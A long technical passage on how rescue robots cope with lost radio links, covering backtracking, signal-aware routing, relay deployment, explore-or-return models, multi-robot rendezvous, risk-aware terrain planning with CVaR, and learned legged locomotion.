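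The published tree handles some of the four situations above better than others. A robot in a narrow passage would normally keep moving and so clear the way. A robot near a fire would backtrack without checking whether the route led through the flames. If a robot with no budget found a victim, it would head back towards contact, which is what the rescuers need. With a budget, it would store the type and position of the find and go on exploring. That may have been reasonable for a contest in which nobody was really injured, but a rescue team would probably want the budget to end early when the robot had a victim to report.

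There is little evidence on how much the backtracking rule helps or hurts. In its first preliminary run, CERBERUS let one robot continue beyond radio range and scored 7 points. In the second, it kept every robot in range as a precaution, covered less new ground and scored 6. Staying in range would be expected to reduce the area covered, but the one-point difference means little because the organisers had rearranged the course and the team had changed its planner and some of its detection settings.

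Any fallback behaviour also has limits. In the first run, the robot that had permission to leave radio range got a foot stuck in a railway track. Its motors drew too much current as it tried to move on, and it shut down. In the deciding round, the four ANYmals spent between 14% and 27% of their autonomous operating time going home or recovering from problems. Only some of that time was due to lost links, but it gives an idea of how much searching time a cautious robot gives up.

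### Planning towards a better signal

Backtracking works without any knowledge of the radio network. A robot that knew where the signal was good could take a more direct route to it, or avoid losing contact. *RCAMP* (Caccamo, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner that maps signal strength as the robot drives and uses the map to choose routes.

The usual formula for the received signal strength (RSS) in decibels, at a distance d from the transmitter, is

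RSS(d) = RSS(d₀) − 10η log₁₀(d/d₀) − S − M.

Here d₀ is a reference distance (usually 1 m), S is the loss caused by objects in the way, and M is the fluctuation caused by reflections. The number η describes how quickly the signal weakens with distance, and is 2 in open air. Caccamo and colleagues used 3 in their simulated disaster sites, so doubling the distance leaves an eighth of the power instead of a quarter.

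A real robot can seldom use this formula to predict the signal, because it would have to know where the transmitter is, and responders often move transmitters. RCAMP therefore relies on the robot's own readings. It uses a Gaussian random field, a statistical method that estimates the value at a new place from readings taken elsewhere and also calculates how uncertain the estimate is. The closer two places are, the more the method expects their signals to vary together. For two places a distance D apart, this relationship is proportional to

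exp(−D²/w²),

where w is a length that the program adjusts to fit the readings. If w were 10 m, the value would be 37% at 10 m but only 2% at 20 m. The map is therefore informative about places near the robot's past route and says almost nothing about unexplored ground far ahead, where the estimate falls back to a constant.

The robot has to travel about 5 m before it has enough readings to start predicting. The program then updates the map with every new reading. While the robot is connected, the program keeps more and more readings, up to a limit. When contact ends, it gradually reduces the number so that it can adapt quickly if the network has changed. This helps when a transmitter has failed, but if the robot has only driven out of range, the program may be discarding the readings that show where the signal was good.

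To choose a route, the planner multiplies distance by one factor for difficult ground and another for poor signal. The signal factor is

1 + λ · α · e^(−t/τ) · (RSS_max − RSS) / (RSS_max − RSS_min),

apart from a tiny term that prevents division by zero. The weight λ sets how much the signal matters, and α is the confidence in the estimate. The exponential term reduces the influence of the signal if the search for a route takes a long time, so that a strict preference for good reception doesn't leave the robot without a route.

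With λ = 2 and full confidence, the planner weights a metre with the weakest signal three times as heavily as a metre with the strongest. If confidence is zero, the factor is 1, so the planner treats ground with an unknown signal as if reception were perfect. This may be acceptable for a robot that is exploring, but it is questionable for one trying to regain contact.

When the robot loses its link, the planner sets the robot's starting position as its goal, or the transmitter's position if that is known. To regain contact, the robot drives towards that goal by a route that takes both terrain and predicted signal into account. If the operator had already given it a destination, it can continue there after regaining contact.

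Caccamo and colleagues tested the RCAMP planner in three simulated scenes, repeating the trials with the robot and transmitters in different positions. In the first, the shortest route led through an area without coverage. RCAMP took a longer route and stayed connected, while an ordinary planner lost contact. In the second, the experimenters switched off one of two transmitters during the drive. The robot connected to the other, rebuilt its signal map and changed its route to stay in range. In the third, an operator drove the robot out of coverage. RCAMP brought it back to a place with a strong enough signal and then took it to its destination.

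These results show that the method can work, but not how often it does. Caccamo and colleagues give no success rates or recovery times and did not use a real robot. They compared RCAMP with a planner that ignores the signal, not with backtracking, which is the relevant alternative after a lost link. A robot whose goal is its starting point will often drive back much the same way with RCAMP as with backtracking. RCAMP should have an advantage when a nearer transmitter exists or the old route was a long detour, but the simulations did not measure this advantage.

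### Dropping relays and finding the network again

A robot can also extend the network by leaving relays along its route. It must drop each relay while it still has contact, because a relay outside the range of the others connects to nothing. Someone or something must therefore predict where the link is about to fail.

CERBERUS left that prediction to its operator. Two of its ANYmals, called Carriers, could each carry four relays. Each relay weighed 245 g and had a two-hour battery. To deploy one, the robot lowered its body and released an electromagnet, and the relay slid to the ground and unfolded its antenna. The operator chose each location because, according to Tranzatto and colleagues, radio signals underground are often unpredictable. But a robot that has already lost contact cannot receive the order to drop a relay.

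Team CoSTAR, which came fifth in the final, used its NeBula software to decide automatically when to drop relays. A wheeled Husky robot could carry six relays and a four-legged Spot two. *An Addendum to NeBula* describes how each robot monitored the strength of the network and the shape of its surroundings. When the signal became too weak, the robot dropped a relay unless another robot had already left one that would cover mostly the same area. A sensor in the release mechanism detected whether the relay had come out or jammed, and after a jam the robot tried again with a new one.

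The robots also shared a map of places where they had measured the network. For each place, the map recorded the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the weakest hop on the best route back to the base, because that hop limits the whole connection. When someone deployed a new relay, the software recalculated the SNR values nearby, using either distance alone or a model that also accounted for walls using the lidar map. The model with walls could predict the SNR to within a few decibels.

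After exploring out of contact, a CoSTAR robot headed for the nearest place with a ratio above 20 dB, or for unexplored ground next to it. At 20 dB, the signal is 100 times as powerful as the noise. The theoretical capacity of a radio channel of bandwidth B is

C = B log₂(1 + SNR),

which gives about 6.7 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth at 20 dB, compared with 1 when signal and noise are equally strong. A robot with a large map to send can therefore save time by going somewhat farther for a better connection.

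The amount of unsent data also determined how long the robot stayed. If the backlog fell below 200 KB on the way, the robot went straight back to exploring. Otherwise, it waited at its destination for the backlog to shrink, unless the network seemed congested. The CERBERUS robots used a simpler test and stopped backtracking as soon as they reconnected. This gets a short report out sooner, but it leaves the robot at the edge of coverage, where it may lose contact again before sending its map.

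CoSTAR still used some backtracking. In a test in a Kentucky limestone mine, a Husky that had been out of range of the base for more than 10 minutes retraced its path until it regained contact. This is sensible because the path leads back to a place where the robot once had a connection, even if the signal map is wrong or a relay has failed since the last update.

### If the way back is blocked

Backtracking works only if the route behind the robot is still passable. At a disaster site, an aftershock may bring down the ceiling, water may rise, or the robot may loosen rubble as it passes. The SubT organisers built this risk into the deciding round, where a hidden mechanism closed an opening after a robot had gone through it, and an object fell from the ceiling when a robot passed nearby.

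The risk grows with the length of the trip. If the route had a 1% chance of becoming impassable each minute, the probability that it was still open would be 95% after 5 minutes but only 77% after 26 minutes. This favours turning back early over carrying on, because the robot will usually have to come back eventually, and the route is more likely to be impassable by then. Carrying on avoids the problem only if the robot has another way out, or if nobody needs the robot or its data back.

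A robot can also reduce the risk by checking the route as it goes. A robot that only repeated its earlier movements in reverse would drive into a flooded section or a new gap without noticing. RCAMP therefore picks a route through the whole map, then keeps recalculating the next stretch from current sensor data so that the robot can get around anything that has changed. The CERBERUS planner could also search the map for another way home. The SubT final had many connections between its tunnel, urban and cave sections, so there was often another route. A mine with a single tunnel may not have one, in which case better planning will not help.

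Once the robot has tried every known route, it can explore in search of another exit or stop and wait. Exploring makes sense if there are unexplored openings and the robot has enough charge, especially if it has found something it hasn't yet reported. Waiting can also work, because people can extend the network to the robot. When Caccamo's team helped Italian firefighters inspect historical buildings after the earthquake in Amatrice, people regularly had to move the wireless access points so that the robots could reconnect. A robot that stops close to the blockage, on the side where it last had contact, is easier to reach this way than one that has gone deeper into the site. A waiting robot should save its battery but keep its radio on.

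## Exploring further or returning to report

Rescuers cannot use anything a cut-off robot has found until it regains contact, but every trip back to report interrupts the search. *An Addendum to NeBula* sets CoSTAR's robots the aim of getting as many distinct findings as possible to the base in the time available. A robot can fall short by turning back too early, with little to report, or by carrying on until something stops it from returning. To decide whether to turn back, it has to estimate what it would find by going further.

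### Choosing the next place to search

Most exploring robots use frontier exploration. The robot divides its map into cells that are free, occupied or unknown. A frontier is a boundary between free and unknown cells, such as a doorway the lidar has not yet scanned beyond. The robot drives to a frontier, its sensors fill in some of the unknown cells, and new frontiers appear farther on. The search ends when no reachable frontiers are left.

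With several frontiers on the map, the planner has to score them. Rossano, Lim and How (2026), in *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows*, list the usual ingredients as the distance to the frontier, the expected information gain and the distance from places teammates are already searching. Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the map. If a cell is occupied with probability p, its uncertainty in bits is

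H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A cell the robot knows nothing about has p = 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1 bit. If a lidar scan makes the robot 95% sure of the cell, 0.29 bits remain, so the gain is 0.71 bits. A doorway that would reveal 400 such cells has an expected gain of about 285 bits, and an alcove with 40 cells about 29. If the doorway is 30 m away and the alcove 2 m, a planner that divides gain by distance visits the alcove first.

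The CERBERUS planner worked on two scales. According to Tranzatto and colleagues, it first scattered candidate waypoints in a box around the robot and connected them where it could do so without a collision. For legged robots, it also checked that each connection had ground below it and was not too steep. It then calculated the shortest path to each waypoint and chose the one that should reveal the most unknown volume. When nothing nearby was worth exploring, it used a sparser map of the whole site to send the robot to a promising frontier it had passed earlier.

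CoSTAR's planner also combined a detailed local map with a sparse global one, but it planned a sequence of frontiers and preferred sequences that gained information early. If the robot may have to break off, a route that starts with a room of 400 cells is better than one that leaves that room until last, even if both reveal the same 500 cells in the same time. To decide when to leave a local area for a distant frontier, the planner multiplied each option's expected coverage by the probability that the robot could carry out the plan, and chose the option with the higher result. In a Los Angeles subway station, a robot without this rule headed into a cluttered area where it expected a lot of new coverage, and moved slowly until it reached a gap it could not get through. When the team replayed the recorded data with the rule switched on, the planner recommended leaving for another frontier before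 the robot reached the gap, but a replay cannot show what the robot would have achieved at the other frontier.

Information gain measures unseen space, which is only loosely related to where people are. A sports hall has far more unseen space than a collapsed stairwell, even if everyone was on the stairs when the building came down. Rescuers who know where people were could give those areas extra weight before the robot leaves radio range.

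### How long to keep searching

A simple model shows how a robot's unreported finds should affect its decision to explore further or return. Suppose the robot has spent T minutes driving out beyond radio range and holds m unreported finds. It makes an average of r new finds per minute. It returns by retracing its path at the same speed. In both directions, it risks being disabled or trapped at a rate of h per minute, and if that happens it loses all its unreported finds.

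If the robot explores for another t minutes, it will hold m + rt finds on average. To report them, it must survive those t minutes and then t + T minutes of driving back. The expected number of reported finds is therefore

E(t) = (m + rt) · e^(−h(2t + T)).

This peaks where its derivative is zero:

[r − 2h(m + rt)] · e^(−h(2t + T)) = 0, which gives t = 1/(2h) − m/r.

Each extra minute of exploration adds r finds but exposes everything on board to two more minutes of danger, one out and one back. If h is the chance per minute of losing the robot, the expected loss exceeds the gain once the robot holds more than r/(2h) finds. The T minutes it already needs to drive back do not affect this threshold, because it must make that drive whenever it turns around.

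With h = 0.01 and one find every 20 minutes (r = 0.05), a robot with no finds should explore for another 50 minutes. A robot with one find should explore for another 30 minutes, and a robot with two finds for another 10. With three finds the formula gives a negative number, so the robot should return immediately.

At this level of danger, a robot that explores for 50 minutes and drives 50 minutes back has only a 37% chance of arriving. The model allows such a low chance because it counts only finds and gives the robot itself no value. When m is zero, the rate r also drops out of the formula, so a robot with no finds would search for 50 minutes even in a place where there is almost nothing to find. In practice, losing the robot always matters, because it costs money and its map of places where it found nobody could save rescuers from searching them. If the robot and its map are together worth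 as much as one find, m goes up by one and every search time above gets 20 minutes shorter.

The formula also assumes that the robot fixes its turning time in advance. If it recalculates as it goes and finds nothing, it keeps getting the same answer and never turns back. With constant rates, the best rule is to return on the third find, regardless of the time, because three is the first whole number above r/(2h) = 2.5. A robot that follows this rule from the edge of radio range delivers 1.09 finds on average, compared with 0.92 for one that always turns back after 50 minutes. However, the rule depends on knowing r. A long search without a find suggests that r is lower than expected, and a robot that halves its estimate of r should return on the second find.

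### Changing the assumptions

The return may be safer than the way out because the robot has already crossed that ground, or more dangerous, as it was for the Solem and Quince. If the rates are h₁ on the way out and h₂ on the way back, 2h in the formula becomes h₁ + h₂.

Victims may also get worse while they wait. If everyone's chance of survival falls at a rate d per minute until the robot reports, d acts like extra danger to the robot, so 2h becomes 2(h + d). The effect is small for people who are trapped but stable, since their chances fall over days, but large for someone bleeding heavily.

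| Further minutes of exploration | No finds | One find | Two finds | Three finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Return half as dangerous | 67 | 47 | 27 | 7 |
| Return twice as dangerous | 33 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Victims' chances fall by 1% a minute | 25 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Finds also differ in value. Each object in the SubT final scored one point, so counting them equally was right there, but a living person matters far more than a backpack. Suppose one find in five is a living victim worth ten points and the others are worth one each. The robot then gains 0.14 points a minute on average and should return once it has 7 points to report. It should therefore return at once if it finds a living victim, but with only a backpack to report it still has 43 minutes to explore.

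The most serious simplification is that the mission ends when the robot reports. A real robot can go out again, so the distance to a signal matters after all. The round trip to report takes only two minutes if the signal is one minute away, but 40 minutes if it is 20 minutes away.

In *PRoID*, Kim, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that accounts for this distance. The robot divides the amount of unreported map it holds by the time it needs to reach the base, which gives the rate at which it would deliver information by returning now. It then calculates the same rate for a trip that visits the next frontier first, including the new information it expects to gain there. It returns if the first rate is more than α times the second, where α is at least 1 and a higher value favours exploration. Suppose a robot is 120 seconds from the base with 600 unreported cells. The next frontier is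 30 seconds from the robot and 140 seconds from the base, and should reveal 100 more cells. Returning now delivers 5 cells a second, and exploring first delivers 700/170, or about 4.1. The robot returns if α = 1 and explores if α = 1.25.

To estimate what lies beyond the frontier, the planner uses a neural network that has learned from floor plans how buildings usually continue. A second version, PRoID-Safe, adds the robot's chance of surviving to time t, which is

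e^(−(t/λ)^k).

When k = 1, the danger is constant, as in the model above with h = 1/λ. When k is greater than 1, the danger grows the longer the robot is out, which describes dangers such as a spreading fire or an overheating motor.

In simulations on floor plans of real buildings, both versions outperformed fixed reporting schedules, and their advantage was greater when robots could fail. These conditions were easier than those at a disaster site, because the simulated robots knew the values of λ and k and could communicate whenever they were within a set distance, regardless of obstacles between them. A network trained on intact floor plans may also predict rooms that a collapse has destroyed.

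### Keeping enough energy to return

Battery charge limits the trip even when there is nothing to report. Suppose a robot has a 60-minute battery and leaves contact with a full charge. Its planner costs the return at 1.3 times the way out, to allow for detours, and holds 5 minutes in reserve. The latest turning point t satisfies

t + 1.3t + 5 = 60,

so t is about 24 minutes. The factor of 1.3 would be too low for a robot that has driven down a long ramp and has to climb back up, so a good planner would estimate the energy for the actual route. The CERBERUS planner's endurance check before each new stretch works better than a single calculation at the start, because it can take account of charge the robot has wasted getting unstuck.

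This battery can't support the 50 minutes calculated for a robot with no finds, so the robot usually turns back because of its energy limit. It has only a 12% chance of making three finds within 24 minutes. A robot that always turns back at 24 minutes delivers 0.74 finds on average, compared with 0.75 if it also turns back early on its third find. With these numbers, a plain timer for time out of contact, like the one CERBERUS used, loses almost nothing. It loses more when finds differ in value. In the example with victims worth ten points, returning after finding the first living victim raises the expected score by about 8%, and rescuers also hear about that person sooner.

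The energy the robot must reserve also depends on whether it has to return to base or only send its message. Suppose the first 10 minutes of the drive are within radio range. The robot still has to turn back after 24 minutes to reach the base. If it only needs to get back into range, it can turn back after almost 30 minutes, but its battery may run out on the way to the base, and someone would then have to collect it. That risk is reasonable in a stable building, but not where the stranded robot would block a passage.

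*OpenSpace Lab Solution to the IROS 2026 Indoor Exploration Competition* (2026), a contest entry at a major robotics conference, cautiously combines the two. Its planner estimates the number of steps to the first point on the return path where it predicts a signal. It compares this with the number of steps to the base minus 20, takes the larger number, and adds a margin. Counting on a signal before the base can therefore lower the estimate by at most 20 steps, which limits the damage if the prediction is wrong. When the remaining budget falls to this estimate plus a further margin, the robot stops exploring and heads for the base.

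### Meeting points and data carriers

A team can keep searching while one of its robots reports. *Intermittent Connectivity for Exploration in Communication-Constrained Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) uses one plan to send robots to frontiers and another to carry what they have learned to a fixed base station. In later systems, the robots arrange this among themselves. In *iHERO*, for example, two robots planning their next meeting also decide whether one of them should visit the operator before then.

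In *FlyKites* (2025), the robots form a ring in which each one meets only its two neighbours, and the operator sets the longest acceptable interval between visits. When two robots meet, they compare the last times robots returned to the operator. If the limit would expire before their next meeting, one of them must return to the operator. *BodyGuards* (2026) uses a similar ring and lets a robot explore further if it would otherwise arrive early for a meeting.

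The interval limits how long the operator waits for a visit, but not how long news of a particular find takes to arrive. If neighbours meet every 5 minutes and the find is three links away from the robot due to return, the news can take up to 15 minutes to reach that robot. Finding a living victim would justify a robot leaving the ring and going straight to the operator.

Fixed meetings also take time away from exploration. The robots must choose a meeting point on an incomplete map, and by the time the meeting is due they may both be far beyond it. If they rely on chance encounters instead, they may go for long periods without contact and search the same rooms twice. Rossano and colleagues propose a compromise called MACE. As a scheduled meeting approaches, each robot looks for a route that passes through unexplored frontiers and still reaches a place where the two could communicate in time.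 It takes such a route if there is one. Otherwise, it keeps exploring until the next opportunity. After many missed opportunities, a meeting becomes compulsory. In simulation, MACE reduced total exploration time by up to 23% compared with existing strategies, although the simulation always gave the robots their exact positions.

*RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration* (2026) also found that requiring a full rendezvous for every transmission led to the slowest exploration and the longest paths. In a Y-shaped environment with 10 MB to send, an adaptive method finished 23.7% sooner on average than the alternatives. Both comparisons measured how quickly the robots explored. A rescue team may accept a slower search if a compulsory rendezvous guarantees that news of a victim gets out.

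A robot can avoid much of the drive back by handing its data to a teammate. In the system of Kim and colleagues, a returning robot that comes within range of a teammate closer to the base transfers its data and resumes exploring. The *OpenSpace Lab Solution to the IROS 2026 Indoor Exploration Competition* starts a relay only when enough unreported map cells have built up, some time has passed since the last relay, the remaining exploration allowance is low and a connected teammate is closer to the base. These conditions keep robots from interrupting their search to relay only a few cells.

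The turning model can include a handover. If the carrier has a probability q of reaching the base, the m finds it copied from the first robot count as only m(1 − q) in that robot's calculation. When a robot hands two finds to a carrier that is 90% reliable, they count as 0.2 finds, and the recommended exploration time rises from 10 minutes to 46. This works only if the first robot keeps its own copy. Kim and colleagues leave delegated areas out of a robot's unreported total, which avoids duplicate deliveries but could leave a find unreported if the carrier fails. For something as important as a victim's position, the robot should keep counting the find until the base confirms receipt.

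### Coordination without messages

If robots cannot exchange messages at all, they can still respond to the same signals in their surroundings. Baek and Martin (2025), in *X–SYCON*, simulated a swarm that works this way, modelled on how plants draw water through their tissue. Each task, such as an incident that needs attention, produces a "demand" field that spreads out and fades with distance. Blocked cells produce a hazard field in the same way. A robot looks at the four cells next to it and moves to the one with the highest value of

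U = demand − κ · hazard,

with a small deduction for crowding. The number κ sets how strongly it avoids hazards. When the first robot reaches a task, the demand there increases for a while and draws others in to help. The distance at which a task attracts robots is roughly √(D/λ), where D is how fast the field spreads and λ here is how fast it fades. A field that spreads four times as fast reaches twice as far.

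Baek and Martin ran 2,560 simulations on a 33 × 33 grid, with 10 to 100 robots and different numbers of tasks and obstacles. Adding robots sharply reduced the share of tasks that nobody completed in time, but produced a much smaller increase in the number completed. With 25 robots, a stronger obstacle penalty (a higher κ) led to more missed tasks. The robots already could not enter blocked cells, so the stronger penalty mainly kept them out of usable corridors beside the obstacles.

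It is uncertain whether this method would work in rubble. The simulated robots were identical, sensed the fields perfectly and had no battery limits, and Baek and Martin did not test the method on hardware. The simulation creates the demand field automatically. In a real building, the field would have to be a physical signal that spreads from the victim to the robot, such as sound, light or exhaled gas, and an unconscious person under concrete may produce very little of it. Even if the method worked, it would not solve the reporting problem, because the robots gather at the task without telling anyone outside.

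A robot that never comes back also provides evidence of a hazard somewhere along its path, if the people at the base know which way it went. *Bayesian Networks for Path-Based Sensors* (Srivastava, Kontoudis and colleagues, 2026) treats each trip, whether or not the robot returns, as a single measurement of the whole path, and counts a return as evidence that the path is safe.

Suppose each cell of a map has a 3.1% chance of containing a hazard, a hazard destroys 90% of the robots that enter its cell, and 5% of robots break down for unrelated reasons. A robot sets out across ten cells and does not return. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hazard in each of those cells rises to about 10%. If the robot had returned, the chance would have fallen to 0.3%. If a second robot then crosses five of the same cells and returns, the chance falls to under 2% in those five and rises to 15% in the other five,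 because any hazard that destroyed the first robot is now more likely to be there. The base has narrowed down where a hazard is likely to be without receiving a message from either robot while it was out.

An exact calculation becomes unmanageable after many trips, so the program updates an approximate map of hazards after each round. Earlier methods calculated a separate map for every cell where the robot might have been destroyed, then averaged the maps. Srivastava and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which, to relate the hazards, where the robot might have been destroyed and its failure to return in one calculation. The program then chooses the next paths based on the information they are likely to provide.

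The researchers tested the method in simulation on a 15 × 15 grid with seven hidden hazards, running 15 trials for each combination of method and number of robots sent out at once. They counted the robots destroyed before uncertainty about the hazards fell to a tenth of its starting value. With three, five or seven robots at a time, the new method reduced losses by 79.12% on average when hazards destroyed 70% of the robots that met them, and by 88.32% when they destroyed 90%.

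At 70% lethality, with three robots sent out at a time, the new method cut average losses from 464.9 robots to 54.7, but no rescue team has 55 robots to lose in finding seven hazards. Sending out seven at a time raised the method's losses to 86.6, probably because robots that leave together cannot learn from one another's losses. The method also assumes that hazards stay where they are and occur independently, but a collapse can create several in one place and then move them.

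The reasoning is still useful for deciding where to send a second robot after the first disappears, as long as the calculation allows for ordinary breakdowns. If 30% of robots failed for unrelated reasons instead of 5%, the loss in the example would raise the chance of a hazard in each cell only to about 6%. The base also needs to have the robot's path, which is difficult with frontier exploration because the robot chooses its route as it goes. The robot should therefore send the first few frontiers it plans to visit, and the latest time it should be back, before it leaves radio range.

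## Judging terrain, faults and uncertainty

Traversability is an estimate of whether a robot can cross a piece of ground, and at what risk. While the operator has a link to the robot, they can check this estimate against the camera picture and stop the robot if the software has mistaken a puddle for solid floor. If the link is lost, the robot has to rely on the estimate alone, and notice and recover from any mistakes without help.

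### Turning laser points into a map of risk

CoSTAR's ground robots used the STEP planner (Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning). The method first appeared in *STEP* (2021). In a longer paper, also titled *STEP*, Dixit, Fan and colleagues (2023) describe the version the team took to the SubT final.

The software merges recent lidar scans into one cloud of points, using odometry to line them up. It separates the ground from walls and ceilings, divides the ground into a grid and estimates the height of each cell with a Kalman filter. It assigns higher uncertainty to cells with few measurements. The software then compares the grid with the robot's abilities. It treats points at the height of the robot's body as obstacles and large height differences between neighbouring cells as steps, and it uses the slope to judge whether the robot might tip over.

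The limits depend on the machine. A Husky has 10 cm of ground clearance, so a 10 cm step matters. To detect one from 100 m away, the robot would need to estimate its orientation to within 0.06 degrees. STEP therefore uses looser limits for distant ground. This avoids false alarms, but the robot may detect a real step only when it gets close.

Holes are harder to detect because they reflect little or nothing back to the lidar, so they appear as gaps in the point cloud, just like ground the lidar has not scanned yet. When a robot turned out of a narrow passage into a new room, an early check marked false holes all over the floor. STEP now marks a hole only if nothing blocks the view and the robot has looked at the spot from different enough positions.

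A robot cannot tell dry concrete from wet clay of the same shape by geometry alone, but it can learn the difference by driving. It records how a patch of ground looks from a distance, then measures the shaking or slipping when it gets there. A program trained on many such pairs can predict shaking or slipping from appearance, without anyone having to label the pictures. Dixit and colleagues cite systems that learn terrain roughness or achievable speed in roughly this way. The training data are biased, though, because they come from ground the robot made it across, so they lack examples of hazards that would destroy it, such as a shaft it could fall down.

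CoSTAR's Spot robots had a learned slip detector that used joint positions and forces. To train it, people watched replays of earlier walks and marked the moments when the robot slipped. According to *An Addendum to NeBula*, if the predicted probability of a slip rose above 50%, the robot switched for 60 seconds to a more stable gait, such as a crawl with three feet always on the ground. The software can also raise the risk assigned to that place on the map, which helps if the robot has to come back the same way.

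### Smoke, dust, water and darkness

The SubT organisers expected robots to cope with dust, fog, mist, smoke, water and darkness, according to Tranzatto and colleagues. Darkness is the easiest of these, because robots can carry lamps for their cameras. But in dust, the lamps light up the particles in front of the lens and wash out the picture.

Smoke and dust also affect lidar. If the particles reflect a pulse, the software may map an obstacle in empty air. If they scatter the pulse so that nothing returns, the result looks like a hole. Either way, the robot may stop in front of a passage it could have used. Filtering out isolated points removes some of the smoke from the map, but can also remove a thin wire or reinforcing bar.

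Water can cause the opposite mistake if the software treats the flat surface as solid floor. Mud and water usually return a weak laser signal, and deep water returns very few points. STEP therefore treats a gap surrounded by weak returns as water, and a gap surrounded by normal returns as a drop. Dixit and colleagues call their classification of mud coarse and suggest adding camera images, which would help in clear air but not in smoke.

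Radar has a longer wavelength than laser light and passes through smoke and dust much better, so Daun (2024) investigated adding it to a lidar mapping system in *Localization, Mapping and Exploration with Mobile Ground Robots in Disaster Environments*. Radar gives a coarser picture than lidar, so it is more useful for following a corridor than for finding a 10 cm step.

Daun also worked on errors caused by the robot's own movement. A lidar that scans ten times a second takes 0.1 seconds per sweep. If the robot tips forward off a brick at 60 degrees per second, it turns by 6 degrees during the sweep, enough to shift a point 5 m away by half a metre. Daun's method estimates the robot's continuous path during the sweep, so the software can place each measurement based on where the robot was at that instant.

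### Judging a route by its worst outcomes

These errors leave the planner with a range of possible costs for each route. Suppose route A costs 10 with 95% probability and 100 otherwise, perhaps because a slab might tip. Route B always costs 16. The average cost of A is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5,

so a planner that compares averages chooses A. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst given share of outcomes. In the worst 5%, A costs 100 and B still costs 16, so a planner that uses this measure chooses B.

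The share of worst outcomes to average over is a matter of choice. In the worst 10% of outcomes for route A, half cost 100 and half cost 10, so the average is 55. Over the worst half, the average is 19. The two routes break even when the planner averages over the worst 75%, so even a mildly cautious planner would choose B.

STEP calculates CVaR for each cell from the mean cost μ and its uncertainty σ:

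CVaR = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α).

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and α sets the level of caution. With α = 0.95, the planner considers the worst 5% of outcomes. The fraction that multiplies σ is about 0.2 for α = 0.1, 0.8 for α = 0.5 and 1.8 for α = 0.9.

The value of α controls how readily the robot crosses ground it has not seen properly. A distant cell with a mean cost of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.3 has a CVaR of 0.26 at α = 0.1, which STEP's maps show as moderate. At α = 0.9 its CVaR is 0.73, which the maps show as risky because it is above 0.5. If the robot moves closer and the uncertainty falls to 0.1, the CVaR at α = 0.9 drops to 0.38 and the cell becomes moderate.

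The formula assumes that costs follow a normal distribution, which poorly describes a slab that either holds or tips. Route A has a standard deviation of 19.6, so the formula gives it a CVaR of 55 at α = 0.95, when the correct value is 100. The planner would still choose B at a cost of 16, but if B cost 60, it would wrongly choose A.

STEP scores a route by adding up the CVaR of its cells. If the errors in 100 equally uncertain cells were independent, they would partly cancel, and the sum's allowance for uncertainty would be ten times too large. The sum is more reasonable when the errors share a cause, such as a wrong estimate of the robot's position.

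A search program finds the route with the lowest total, which includes a small penalty for distance. A second program then plans the next stretch in detail, within limits on speed, acceleration and tilt. If it finds no good solution, it chooses the collision-free movement with the lowest penalty from a stored set. If every movement leads to a collision, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

The right level of caution changes during a mission. An unreported find is a reason to raise α, because losing the robot would also mean losing the find. If all its safe routes are blocked, the robot may need a lower α to move at all. STEP lowers α gradually when the robot is trapped, so that it accepts only as much extra risk as it needs to escape.

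### STEP's field tests

Dixit and colleagues first compared levels of caution in 50 simulations on random maps, each with a goal 8 m away. Low values of α gave shorter paths, while α = 0.95 led to long detours over statistically safer ground. The setting worked as intended, but conditions were easier than at a real site because the simulated robots always knew their exact position.

The team then used STEP on Husky and Spot robots in an abandoned Los Angeles subway, a lava tube, a Kentucky limestone mine and the SubT final. In the subway, a Husky avoided a low pile of metal that it could probably have crossed. The estimated risk of poorly scanned areas fell as the robot came closer. The SubT course included a warehouse arranged to look like an earthquake had hit it, a passage full of pipes and debris, and a cave opening so low that a person would have to crawl. Dixit and colleagues report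 that the robots planned safe paths and got through all of them.

The tests show that the method runs on real robots in difficult places, but we can't tell how much CVaR contributed because Dixit and colleagues give no failure rates and did not run a planner based on average costs over the same ground. At least one robot fell during the SubT final event.

STEP also assumes that the ground does not move. It cannot predict falling debris or rubble that shifts under the robot, and it rates a piece of ground the same at every speed. This is a serious limitation in a collapsed building, where a slab may have a suitable shape and still give way.

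### Learning to walk in simulation

A legged robot must keep its balance to follow a route over rubble. In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning in simulation as a widely used way to develop walking controllers. A program called the policy chooses a simulated robot's movements and receives a numerical reward for results such as moving at the requested speed. Over thousands of hours of simulated walking, training adjusts the policy to earn more reward.

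The policy's inputs are the requested movement, the joints' angles, speeds and torques, and the body's rotation and acceleration. Many policies also receive the shape of the ground from lidar or depth cameras. Policies usually output a target position for each joint, typically 50 to 200 times a second. A faster motor controller converts the targets into torques. The networks have fewer than 10 million adjustable parameters, which makes them small enough to run on board without a link.

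A simulation never matches the real robot exactly, so engineers measure how the real motors respond and randomly vary properties such as friction and mass during training. A policy that has learned to control many slightly different simulated robots is more likely to work on the real one. However, according to Frey and colleagues, this training produces an average way of walking that does not perfectly suit any particular robot or place. Newer policies estimate properties such as friction and mass as the robot walks, and adapt to them.

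Engineers can train a policy to handle wrong maps by shifting, blurring or deleting parts of the simulated ground map while leaving the joint measurements accurate. The policy then learns to rely less on the map and more on the joint measurements when, for example, a foot meets ground 5 cm higher than the map shows. This helps when the map has the size of a step wrong, but it does not help much when the floor is missing, because the robot may already have moved its weight forward by the time its foot fails to touch the ground.

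Some recent walking policies work without a map. Dowdy and Vaz (2026), in *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion*, trained one for the Unitree B1, a heavy four-legged robot. It outputs torques directly and does not need the robot's speed to be measured. In simulation, the robot reached 3.5 m/s, crossed rough terrain and walked up and down stairs without cameras or lidar. Such a policy could keep a robot walking in thick smoke, though something else would still have to choose the direction.

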